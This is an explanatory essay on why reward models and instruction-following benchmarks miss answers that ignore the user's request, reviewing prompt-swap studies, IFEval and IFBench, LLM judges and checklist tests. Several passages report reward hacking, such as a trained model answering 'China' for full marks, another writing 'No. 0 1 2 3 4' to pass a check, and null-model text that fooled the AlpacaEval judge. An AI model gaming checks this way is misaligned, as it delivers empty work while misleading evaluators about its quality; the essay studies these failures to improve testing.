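| Reward model | Drop under random prompts | Own prompt beat all four random ones | Drop under related prompts |
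|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |

By chance, an answer's own prompt would rank ahead of the four random ones 20% of the time. If the scores followed a bell curve, a drop of three standard deviations would move an average answer into the bottom 0.2%.

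Related prompts caused smaller drops in all six models, although for Tulu-3 the difference was only 0.01. Even so, an answer scored higher with its own prompt than with any of the three related ones in 94% to 97% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Superficial differences between prompts don't explain these drops. Rewording a prompt without changing the task moved the scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, and random prompts of matching length caused nearly the same drops as other random prompts. When every answer was replaced with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help," the original prompt beat the four random ones only 19% to 21% of the time, as expected by chance. The size of the drop therefore depends on the answer as well as on the reward model, since an answer that suits every prompt equally fits just as well after a swap.

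The measured drop also depends on formatting. The input format for most of these models includes a marker at the end of the answer. Without it, URM's drop under random prompts shrank from 3.25 to 0.28, and ArmoRM's from 3.64 to 0.68. A researcher who left the marker out by mistake would conclude that these models hardly use the prompt.

### How both results can be true

Suppose a reward model adds 4 points to any on-topic answer and otherwise scores only polish. The router list gets 1 point for polish, and the short, specific answer about the printer gets −1.

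| Prompt | Router list | Short printer answer | List's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full message, including the working laptop | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "My printer won't connect, help" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "How do I bake bread?" | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Both answers lose 4 points under the bread question, so this reward model would do well in the *Poolwise* test. The list leads by 2 points under every prompt, which matches what Mao and colleagues found. *Poolwise* also points out, in its discussion of earlier work, that a test based on score gaps cancels any change the two answers share.

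The most important comparison is between the first two rows. The list is a reasonable reply to the vague message, but the short answer is a better reply to the full one, so the list should lead only for the vague message. This reward model gives it the same lead in both cases. Neither swap directly tests for this fault, because neither measures whether a reward model scores a generic answer above a specific one when the request calls for the specific one.

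Reward models score an answer lower under the wrong prompt even though, as the loss derivation showed, they can fit their training comparisons without giving any credit for being on topic. *Poolwise* reports a controlled experiment that trained small models (1.7 billion parameters) on the same data with different training goals. Models trained on ordinary comparisons lowered an answer's score by an average of 2.00 standard deviations under random prompts, and models trained to predict human ratings lowered it by 2.75. Neither group saw mismatched prompts in this training, so the drop comes from how the models generalise. Pretraining is a likely source, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

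### Measuring the prompt-free part of a gap

Mao and colleagues also give an exact definition of how much of a gap is independent of the prompt. For two given answers, the prompt-free gap is the number g that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − g) = 1/2

If we subtracted g from the gap, the reward model would score the two answers equally on average. In the table above, the gap is always 2, so g = 2 and no part of the gap depends on the prompt.

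Suppose a better reward model gives the list a lead of −1 under the full message and +3 under the vague one. If both prompts count equally, g = 1, because subtracting 1 from each lead gives −2 and +2, and σ(−2) and σ(2) average to 1/2. These differences are the prompt-related parts. This model scores the list somewhat higher in general, but the request determines which answer scores higher in each case.

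Averaging the scores would be simpler but can mislead. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one answer scores a million points under 0.1% of prompts and zero under the rest, while another scores zero under that 0.1% and 1 point under the rest. The first answer has a far higher average (about 1,000 against 0.999) but loses under 99.9% of prompts. Averaging preferences avoids this because a preference can't exceed 100%, however large the gap in scores.

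The result still depends on which prompts go into the average. In principle, each prompt should count in proportion to how likely it is to have produced the two answers. For datasets where nobody can compute that probability, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other prompts. If the other prompts are about bread and tax returns, the prompt-free gap is weak evidence of how the reward model would treat two different requests about printers.

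### The gap often shrinks

The invented scores show that the two results are compatible, but most of the reward models in *Poolwise* didn't produce scores like these. The paper's appendix reports how closely each model's scores followed human ratings when two answers shared a prompt. A value of 0.40 means that when people rated one answer a standard deviation higher than the other, the reward model scored it 0.40 standard deviations higher.

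| Reward model | Under the answers' own prompt | Under random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.06 |

These values would have stayed the same if the gaps had. Only Tulu-3 came close, keeping about three quarters of the better answer's advantage, while the other five models kept a third or less. On the older HelpSteer data, the advantage reversed for three of the six models, and the answer people had rated higher scored lower under random prompts. A change in the overall spread of the scores could not explain these reversals, though it could shrink an advantage.

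The reversal may happen because better answers fit their request more closely. Instructions for making a printer forget a network are clearly out of place under a question about bread, but a vague paragraph about being patient and checking each step is less obviously so. If this is right, a random swap partly measures how specific an answer is.

QRM-Llama3-8B may be closer to Tulu-3 than to the other five. The choice of data could also explain the difference. Mao and colleagues used pairs from datasets QRM had trained on, and a reward model can fit pairs it has already seen from the answers alone. Running both tests on the same models and data would settle the question. Until then, the unchanged gap is evidence about only one reward model.

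### Similar requests with different answers

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Contrast Instructions, a test built from requests that look alike but need different answers. This is harder than telling apart unrelated questions, such as one about printers and one about bread. In one pair, the first request asks what "RAM" stands for in computing and the second asks what "ROM" stands for. Another pair asks for the primary colours in the additive colour model and in the subtractive one.

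The pairs came from four datasets, covering questions and answers, translation, summaries and paraphrases. The researchers used a program to measure similarity in meaning and kept pairs that scored between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 would mean almost identical. The reward model then had to score the answer that matched a request above the answer to the other request, and to score each answer higher under its matching request than under the other one. A scorer that used only the answers would get about 50% on both tasks.

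Reward models based on LLaMA-7B chose the right answer 53.6% of the time and the right request 49.4% of the time. The human scores were 82.8% and 81.7%, but they came from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples. On ordinary comparisons from the same four datasets, the reward models agreed with the human preference 75.6% of the time. They had therefore learned a good deal about which answers people prefer but almost nothing about which answer belongs to which request. The loss derivation predicts that this can happen.

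Shen and colleagues also tested whether this affects the finished chatbot. They trained two chatbots on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. One learned from an ordinary reward model and the other from a reward model that had also been trained on contrasting pairs. Human raters judged their answers to 500 questions. They preferred the second chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The next table gives average ratings, with half marks for partial or uncertain cases.

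| Quality of the answer | Ordinary reward model | Also trained on contrasting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Useful and direct | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factually correct | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Both chatbots stayed on topic equally often, but the better reward model made the answers more useful. This would be expected if the starting model already keeps answers on topic and the reward determines how well they address the question. The researchers also noticed that the first chatbot's answers tended to become less useful as they went on. In one example, a user asked whether it is correct to order "a lemonade". The first chatbot said that "lemonade" can't refer to a single glass, then ended by recommending a sentence that used it that way.

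The gain in usefulness was statistically significant, but some of it may come from the extra training examples rather than the contrast between them. The reward models are also old and were fine-tuned with a method that takes little compute, so newer ones are probably better at this task. When *Poolwise* replaced each prompt with the four in its dataset that were closest in meaning, the answer still scored highest with its own prompt in 88% to 98% of cases. This isn't a fair measure of progress, because the closest match in a set of about 500 prompts can still be a very different request, whereas "RAM" and "ROM" differ by one letter.

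### Removing most of the prompt

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF. They then deleted more and more of each prompt, starting from the beginning, instead of swapping prompts.

| Share of the prompt removed | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model relies mainly on the answer. The results can be read more mildly, because the deletions left the end of the prompt, where the user's latest message is. The researchers' analysis found that most of the information needed to judge an answer was near the end. Removing the first 90% of the prompt caused a drop of 3.5 percentage points, while removing only another 7% caused a further drop of 6.6. So the reward model did use the last part of the prompt, and it did only slightly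 worse without the rest.

That is harmless in many conversations. But if the router user had mentioned the working laptop three messages earlier, removing that message would probably make little difference to how well this reward model chose between two answers.

*Poolwise* tested 17 scorers on 163 longer conversations with every turn before the last user message removed. Scores moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, so earlier turns do affect them. But as with a swapped prompt, both answers' scores can move together without changing the preference. This could explain why the two studies seem to differ, but it hasn't been demonstrated, because they used different data.

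Dou and colleagues also measured how much attention the reward model gives each part of the text when it produces the score. Between 60% and 89% of the attention, depending on the layer, went to the markers before and after the prompt. The prompt's text received 5% to 22%, and the answer 6% to 20%. The prompt therefore got about as much attention as the answer, though the researchers interpreted its share as too little. Attention at this final step also doesn't fully show what the model uses. The network processes each word of the answer with access to the prompt, so information about the prompt can reach the score through the answer's words or through the marker between the two.

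The paper also reports that the reward model pays more attention to the prompt when it judges a pair correctly. The published heat maps can't establish this, because they only show how attention to the prompt was divided among ten parts of it. The shares add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect judgements, so they don't show how much attention the prompt received in total.

The paper's most relevant evidence comes from a few prompts that Dou and colleagues edited by hand so that a previously good answer no longer suited the request. The scores stayed high, and in the paper's main illustration the score rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95. This resembles what happens with the router list, but it is the least systematic evidence in the paper, and a few selected cases don't show how often this occurs.

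### How far does the neglect go?

Reward models rarely ignore the prompt so completely that they fail to penalize an unrelated answer. *Poolwise* tested 13 scorers on the older HelpSteer data by swapping each answer's prompt for four random ones. The scorers included models with more than 70 billion parameters and three general language models acting as judges. In 86% to 99% of cases, the answer scored higher with its own prompt than with any of the random ones. Such a reward model would almost always score a bread recipe higher under a question about baking than under one about a printer.

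Reward models have more difficulty telling the original request from a closely related one. *Poolwise* also tested its six main reward models on three kinds of replacement prompt that were closer to the original, with 170 to 199 requests for each kind. With a single replacement, random guessing would favour the original half the time.

| Replacement prompt | Average drop, in standard deviations | Original prompt scored higher |
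|---|---|---|
| A narrower question within the original | 0.70 to 1.29 | 69% to 79% |
| A broader question that includes the original | 0.67 to 1.19 | 90% to 95% |
| A question from a different field | 1.22 to about 3.4 | 97% to 99% |

The result is weakest for the narrower question, but failing to lower the score there is not always a mistake. Suppose a user asks why a printer won't connect and how to stop it happening again. An answer to both parts is also a decent, if slightly long, answer to "why won't it connect?" The broader question is a better test of whether reward models neglect the request because it makes the same answer incomplete, and they lowered the score for it at least 90% of the time.

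That result is encouraging, but an unanswered question is easier to detect than a neglected fact. If a user asks two things and the answer covers one, something is visibly missing. But when a user mentions that the laptop works, the router list still looks complete. The reward model has to infer that the fact makes some of the advice pointless, and none of the three replacements tests whether it can.

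Reward models seem to be weakest at accounting for stated preferences, such as a demand for a certain length or format. *Poolwise* reports that the same six models scored only 30% to 49% on following precise instructions in RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. They scored 95% to 98% on the ordinary chat section of the original RewardBench. The benchmarks differ in difficulty and format, so the gap overstates the effect of the instructions. Still, the low scores fit with Mao and colleagues' finding that a small reward model did worse after training on prompts that asked for the longest or shortest possible answer.

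A reward model can also lower an answer's score for neglecting a detail and still score it above a better answer. The drops for narrower and broader questions were mostly between a fifth and two fifths of the drop for a random prompt, so an answer loses far less for slightly missing the question than for being off topic. If the router list gains a 2-point lead from its polish and loses 1 point for the repeated restart, it still scores higher.

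## Why do benchmark scores miss these answers?

Some benchmarks check only the form of an answer, so they can't detect whether it responds to the request. Others use judges, which can prefer a polished answer to a responsive one. Almost all benchmarks report an average, and a small share of bad answers barely changes it.

### Checks that leave out the subject

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of form. IFEval avoids human ratings, which are slow and hard to reproduce, and model judges, which can be wrong. It uses 25 kinds of demand that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, all capital letters, or no commas. Each of its 541 prompts adds one to three of these demands to an ordinary task.

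The program returns true or false for each demand, and the model passes a prompt only if it meets every demand in it. A looser version of the score also checks altered copies of the answer, such as one without bold type or without the first line, and accepts the answer if any copy passes. A model that begins with "Sure, here it is:" and then follows the instructions exactly can therefore still pass. In 2023, GPT-4 passed 76.9% of the prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

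The result of each check depends on the demand and the answer, but almost never on the task. Take this text:

This subject is important and has a long history. Experts disagree about parts of it, and new research may change current views.

It contains no commas, so it passes "write about X without commas" whether X is printers, income tax or the French Revolution.

A model could pass most of IFEval by following only the formal demands in each prompt, such as 400 words, capitals or particular keywords, and ignoring the task. One demand, to repeat the request word for word, does depend on the task. Giving the same text every time would not earn a high score, because the demands vary between prompts.

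Training can push a model toward such answers. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with checks like these as its only reward. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and got full marks.

Over 180 training steps, the model's IFEval score rose from 71% to 76%, and its score on IFBench, a newer test of the same type, rose from 27% to 43%. Meanwhile, its median answer to a separate set of prompts shrank from 114 words to fewer than 30.

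That experiment is an extreme case, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in current large models. The researchers gave models tasks from IFBench with and without the formal requirements, and three judges rated how well each answer dealt with the task from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for an explanation written without any formal requirement. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check for five numbers but scored 2.00 with the judges.

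Models that passed more checks tended to write worse answers. The models with the highest pass rates also lost the most quality when the researchers added the demands.

Some constraints make a loss of quality unavoidable. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, gives the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Nobody could write a very good summary that way. But an explanation can easily contain five numbers and still explain something.

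### The cost of banning a comma

A model can also obey a simple demand but give a much less thorough answer. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 questions, with and without a ban on certain characters or words, such as commas, bullet points or the word "the". The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, so they would have passed most checks of the kind IFEval uses. But when judges compared the answers side by side, they found the restricted ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model.

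Comprehensiveness scores favour long answers, but a shorter answer is not always worse. To test whether the restricted answers were only more concise, the researchers had GPT-4o list the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and look for them in the restricted ones. On average, only 49.8% of the claims also appeared in the restricted answers. Ten human raters, who did not know which answers were restricted, also rated the restricted ones less comprehensive, by 17%, 27% and 47% for the three models they assessed.

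The bans don't explain all of this loss, because the models wrote much longer answers under the same bans when they first drafted an answer without them and then rewrote it to follow them.

The study shows that a constraint check can give the same score to a full answer and to one with half the content. However, most of the models tested were small, and none was from the latest generation. An answer that loses half its facts is also not necessarily generic, since a short explanation of photosynthesis without commas is still about photosynthesis.

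### Where these tests stand now

IFEval no longer separates good models. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models have overfitted to it, learning its 25 kinds of demand instead of a general skill. IFBench therefore uses 58 new kinds, such as writing two statements for every question. The three models in the first two rows of this table come from *STAIF* (2026), a study of a training method.

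| Test | Prompts | What an answer must do | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | Meet one to three formal demands | GPT-4.1 88%, DeepSeek-v3.2 86%, Gemini 2.5 90% |
| IFBench | 300 | Meet one or two less familiar formal demands | GPT-4.1 39%, DeepSeek-v3.2 40%, Gemini 2.5 40% |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | Meet every criterion that an expert wrote for the prompt | GPT-5 78%, Gemini 3 Pro 75% |

Scores on IFBench have since risen sharply. Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3% on the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company. IFBench is harder than IFEval, but its programs do the same kind of check, so a high score still doesn't show that a model dealt with the task.

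One way to repair such a test is to add minimum standards. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a version of IFEval that gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language. Pyatkin and colleagues reproduce an answer that this rule would catch. A model trained on constraint checks responds to a problem about flower prices by repeating the required keywords in bold. The fixed text about "an important subject" would still pass, because it is fluent and coherent.

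*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts written by experts, who also wrote a checklist for each one. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, so the test depends on the judge being right. The scores in the table date from late 2025 and don't include the newest models.

### Judges and near-miss answers

A judge is given both the request and the answer, so it can in principle detect a mismatch. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which only one follows the instruction.

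In 134 of the pairs, the wrong answer is a reply to a closely related but different instruction, which the researchers found by searching the same dataset. A weak model wrote the right answer. The wrong answer was already in the dataset and came from a stronger model or a person, so it was often better written. In the printer example, a judge might have to choose between a clumsy answer to the user's problem and a polished one about an "offline" printer.

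The researchers then kept only the difficult pairs. ChatGPT compared the two answers in each pair eight times, using four sets of instructions and showing the answers in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair that it mostly got right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. The table compares results on the near misses with results on 100 pairs that the researchers took from existing datasets and edited so that one answer was clearly better.

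| Judge or reward model | Near-miss pairs | Pairs from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked only for its choice | 64.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4, also told to put following the instruction first | 78.7% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4, also writing its own criteria and a model answer | 85.4% | 96.0% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 38.1% | 70.0% |
| Reward model trained on language models' preferences | 17.9% | 68.0% |

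Both reward models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually preferred the near miss. A reward model that gave too much weight to polish would do the same. People found the choice much easier. Two researchers who had not written the pairs agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs from the whole set.

These results overstate how often judges fail on ordinary answers, because the researchers selected pairs that had already misled ChatGPT. But they show that a judge can do well on typical pairs and still overlook many near misses. Reminding GPT-4 to check the instruction also helped a great deal, which suggests that it could detect some of these near misses but had not been checking for them.

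The judges in LLMBar are now old, but Goldstein and colleagues found a related weakness in a 2026 model. They compared its judgments with human labels on 305 cases, each pairing a document with one requirement. A requirement might be that a section on the Ice Hockey World Championships cover the first official tournament. Humans labeled 78 of the cases as failures.

When the judge, Gemma 4 31B, saw the whole document, it accepted 292 cases and caught only 10 of the 78 failures. When it saw only the passage that the requirement applied to, it caught 33. The researchers conclude that the judge mostly had trouble finding the right passage. That can't be the whole explanation, because it still missed more than half of the failures when it saw only that passage. The cases were not a random sample, so these figures don't give an error rate for everyday judging.

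A long general answer may benefit from the same weakness. A judge deciding whether the router list takes account of the working laptop may wrongly accept the item about checking other devices as evidence that it does.

### Scoring answers alone or side by side

A judge may also miss a fault because it has nothing to compare the answer with. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote with and without bans on features such as bullet points. When the judge scored each answer separately, the bans appeared to lower quality by 3.5%. When it saw the restricted and unrestricted answers together, the drop was 23.4%. For the ban on bullet points, separate scoring showed no drop, while side-by-side comparison showed a drop of 12.9%.

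The researchers' explanation is that each sentence in a thin answer can be accurate and well written, and a judge that sees only that answer has no reminder of what is missing. However, the two figures are not fully comparable, because the separate scores combine four qualities while the side-by-side figure covers only comprehensiveness. Seeing two answers together may also make a judge exaggerate the difference between them.

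Comparing two answers also helps only when one of them addresses the request. If two models both send the router user a general list, the judge still has to pick a winner, and the result won't show that both ignored the request.

### One reply for every question

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the user asks. One of the benchmarks was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The most successful null model had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified result from a real model at the time.

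The text was a deliberate attack that exploited the format in which the judge received the answers, so that the judge misidentified what it was comparing. A user would see at once that the text was not an answer, and a model would not produce it just by overlooking a detail about a printer.

The same study also tested fixed replies in plain English that contained only claims to be accurate, relevant and complete. This less publicised test is closer to ordinary failures. The replies won less than 1% of comparisons, so the judge could reject pure self-praise. The router list is much harder to reject because it gives real advice on the right topic, and neither result shows how the judge would have treated it.

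Zheng and colleagues called for benchmarks to add defences against cheating. Some researchers have avoided judges instead. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) gives the null-model result as a reason for using IFEval, which scores answers with a program that no text can manipulate in this way. But unlike a judge, that program mostly doesn't take the task into account.

Other researchers still use judges but give them narrower questions or combine several of them. The judge in AdvancedIF checks one criterion at a time, and Goldstein and colleagues give theirs only the relevant passage. Yoon and colleagues average the scores of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These changes make results depend less on one overall impression, which should help with ordinary failures. None of them fixes AlpacaEval itself, and the studies don't test them against the null-model attack.

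### How averages hide the failure

Even when a judge notices that an answer ignores the request, the benchmark's final score may hardly change. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers ignore the request, and that the judge gives them 6 out of 10 where it would have given 8. The mean is then

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.9

which is only 0.1 lower than if every answer had responded to the request. If the developer made the other answers slightly more polished, so that they scored 8.1 instead of 8, the loss would almost disappear from the average.

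A difference of 0.1 is also hard to distinguish from chance when a benchmark has few answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of 80 answers has a standard error of 0.17. With 805 answers, as in AlpacaEval, the standard error falls to 0.05. A drop of 0.1 would then be noticeable, but the mean would not show which answers caused it.

The effect depends on the scoring method. The starting scores in this table are invented, and the 5% of answers that ignore the request are assumed to be otherwise typical.

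| Scoring method | Score if no answers ignore the request | Score if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| Mean out of 10, judge gives these answers 6 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Mean out of 10, judge gives these answers 2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Wins against an equally good model, these answers always lose | 50% | 47.5% |
| Every criterion must be met, these answers always fail | 78% | 74.1% |
| Constraint checks, these answers still meet the formal demands | 85% | 85% |

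The score does not change under constraint checks and changes most under the all-or-nothing method, provided that the criteria cover the neglected detail and the judge applies them correctly.

### When a generic answer is good enough

Many benchmark prompts are too short or too typical to contain details that should change the answer. For example, one IFEval prompt begins "Who built the first artificial ice rink?" The questions in the banned-character study are mostly requests for general explanations, advice or comparisons, and a standard answer to these is often fine.

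A benchmark can make a common failure look rare if few of its prompts contain details that the answer must take into account. Suppose a model overlooks such details in half the prompts that contain them, but only one benchmark prompt in ten does. The model then ignores the request in 5% of its benchmark answers. On a printer maker's support site, where nearly every message says what the user has already tried, the same model would fail almost half the time.

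AdvancedIF gives some evidence that longer prompts expose more failures. With reasoning on, GPT-5 met every criterion for 86.9% of single-message prompts, but only 73.9% of those that depend on earlier turns. The longer conversations had fewer criteria on average (6.1 compared with 7.4), so the number of criteria doesn't explain the drop. But the criteria also cover style and format, so the missed ones were not all neglected facts. The experts also kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, which makes both failure rates higher than in ordinary use.

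### Are the benchmarks to blame?

Arguably, these benchmarks were never meant to isolate this failure. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval as an objective, repeatable test of demands that a program can verify. Pyatkin and colleagues also examined what their own checks leave out, by having GPT-4.1 rate how well answers dealt with the task once the formal demand was removed from the prompt. A model trained on the checks did worse on this rating than it had before that training.

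An average benchmark score is a reasonable guide for someone choosing a model for many kinds of work. A model that occasionally gives a generic answer may still be the best choice if its other answers are much better. A benchmark that contained only requests with easily missed details would be a poor guide to how well a model programs or translates.

This defence is weaker when people treat a narrow score as a broad one. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis and several developers' technical reports measure instruction following only by the share of IFBench's formal demands that a model meets. A reader could easily take a score of 83% to mean that the model does what people ask 83% of the time. The same model might still tell the router user to restart the router, and it would lose no marks if the answer had the right number of words.

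## How can a test catch these answers?

A test for this failure has to compare the answer with the request. Researchers have done this in four ways, each of which can miss a bad answer: changing one detail of the request, matching answers to requests, writing a checklist for each request, and checking whether a grader can tell the responsive answer from several near misses.

### Change one detail

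The tester writes a request, changes one decisive detail, and sends both versions to the assistant. A third version only rewords the original. For the router example, the three could be:

| Version | What the user reports | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Restarted the router; the laptop connects but the printer doesn't | Looks for a fault in the printer or its link to the network |
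| Changed | Restarted the router; neither the laptop nor the printer connects | Looks for a fault in the router or the provider's line |
| Reworded | Rebooted the router already; printer still won't connect, though the laptop is fine | Gives the same advice as for the original |

A grader decides whether each answer suits its version of the request. The assistant passes only if it answers both the original and the changed request well. If the versions were scored separately, an assistant that sent everybody the router list might pass half the time, because the list is a fair reply to the changed request, apart from the repeated restart.

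*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed that experts make small edits to test questions so that the right answer changes. In a medical example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg raises the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Sometimes the right response to the edited request is a question. In an example from *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026), a user asks for second-quarter net revenue from a table with gross and net columns. If the word "net" is removed, the assistant should ask which figure the user wants.

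Language models do not reliably choose edits that change the correct answer. In one case from *Beyond Accuracy*, a judge gave full marks for plausibility to a change in the patient's sex, but the answer stayed the same. People who know the subject should therefore confirm that the original and edited versions need different answers. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) instead used clinicians to keep only edits that left the majority verdict unchanged. In those cases, an uncertain tone still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one kind of recommendation from 96.0% to 86.6%.

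Since wording alone can change an answer, the test needs a reworded prompt as a control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence that gender affected the model's answers.

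Suppose an assistant's main advice changes in 45 of 100 requests after a decisive edit and in 15 after a rewording. Only the difference of 30 percentage points is evidence that the assistant used the details. Yang and colleagues also match the two edits for the amount of text changed, and resample the pairs 1,000 times to check that the difference is larger than chance would produce. Their most sensitive measures require the model's probabilities for a fixed set of options, so they are hard to apply to free-form advice.

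In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) edited questions about natural hazards, such as how a city's power grid would cope with a wildfire. Some edits changed the hazard or the place, and others changed only the wording. When the hazard or the place changed, Gemini 2.5's answers changed less than GPT-4o's. They suggest that Gemini's answers were more generic. When only the wording changed, Gemini's answers were slightly less consistent than GPT-4o's (0.86 to 0.87, against 0.89), so the first result wasn't just because Gemini was steadier overall.

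A score based on how similar two answers are can easily be misleading, though, because an assistant could open with "Since neither device connects" and then give the same list as before. The grader should compare the advice and ignore sentences that only repeat the request. A pass also shows only that the assistant used the detail the tester changed, so an assistant that responds well to the detail about the laptop might still recommend another restart.

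### Match the answer to its request

In a matching test, a judge reads one answer and several related requests, then picks the one the assistant was answering. This is a multiple-choice version of covering the user's message and guessing it from the answer. For the router example, the choices might be the user's full message, "my printer won't connect, help", a message about a printer that shows as "offline", and one about a house where no device can get online. The score is the share of answers the judge matches correctly.

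With four choices, guessing gives 25%, and with ten it gives 10%. If the judge recognises a share *s* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its score with four choices is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/4

A score of 85% then means that about 80% of the answers were recognisable. On a set of 100 answers, guessing would usually produce a score between 17% and 33%, so a score of 30% is weak evidence that any answers were recognisable. Real judges also don't guess evenly. A judge would probably match the router list to the vague message, so a set of similar lists could score below 25%.

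The other requests offered as choices determine what the test can detect. If they concern bread and tax returns, any answer about printers will pass. Random prompt swaps on reward models have the same weakness. A near-miss answer about clearing the print queue will fail only if the "offline" request is among the choices. Advice to restart the router will count against an answer only if one of the choices comes from a user who hasn't restarted it.

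The easiest way to fool the test is to restate the request. For example, the assistant might write, "You've restarted the router, and your laptop connects but your printer doesn't, so here are some things to try," and then give the router list. The judge can identify the right request from the first sentence alone. GPT-4 Turbo's reply to the angry video game player followed the same pattern.

One remedy is to remove the restatement before the judge sees the answer. Shomee and colleagues do something similar in a related test. They first replace revealing words in the answer with labels, such as "[INFRASTRUCTURE]" for "electrical grid", so that an answer can't score well just by repeating the question's vocabulary. A language model then reads the masked answer and writes five questions that it could be answering, and the score is how close those questions are in meaning to the real one. But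 masking can also hide a detail that the answer used well. A tester could instead show the judge each piece of advice on its own. The judge could still infer that a printer had failed to join a network from "Make the printer forget the network", but not from "contact your provider".

Relevance is also hard to grade consistently. In the study by Shomee and colleagues, two people's relevance ratings of the same answers correlated at only 0.22. On another automatic measure of relevance, Gemini scored higher than GPT-4o (7.08 against 6.69), even though Gemini's answers had changed less when the facts changed.

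Like pointwise mutual information, matching doesn't test whether the advice is correct.

### Write a checklist for each request

A request-specific checklist contains yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to one request must do. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) wrote checklists for 1,024 difficult requests from real users. They combined suggestions from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus into five to ten questions per request, and people reviewed the results. One user wanted a poetic essay on the G20 summit with more than 1,200 words and references to ancient Indian history. The checklist has a question for each of these demands and another about whether the essay has a clear structure.

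In a similar method, TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes two to eight questions from the request and a judge answers them, according to *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025).

The simplest score is the share of questions with a "yes". Here is how two answers to the router user might do:

| Question | Router list | Short printer answer |
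|---|---|---|
| Does the answer avoid asking for another restart? | No | Yes |
| Does it use the working laptop to narrow down the fault? | No | Yes |
| Is the advice accurate for some connection problem? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the answer clearly organised? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the tone polite? | Yes | Yes |

The router list gets 60%, and it would get 75% if the checklist had three more questions about style. A tester looking for responses that ignore context should report the first two questions separately, or fail any answer that misses either. *WildBench* instead has its judge use the checklist as guidance and give the whole answer a single score from 1 to 10, so polish can still make up for a missed detail.

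*WildBench* scores have a correlation of 0.95 with models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers and vote for the better one. This shows agreement about which models are better overall, but not that the checklists catch individual bad answers. AlpacaEval has no checklists and still reached 0.89 after its correction for length.

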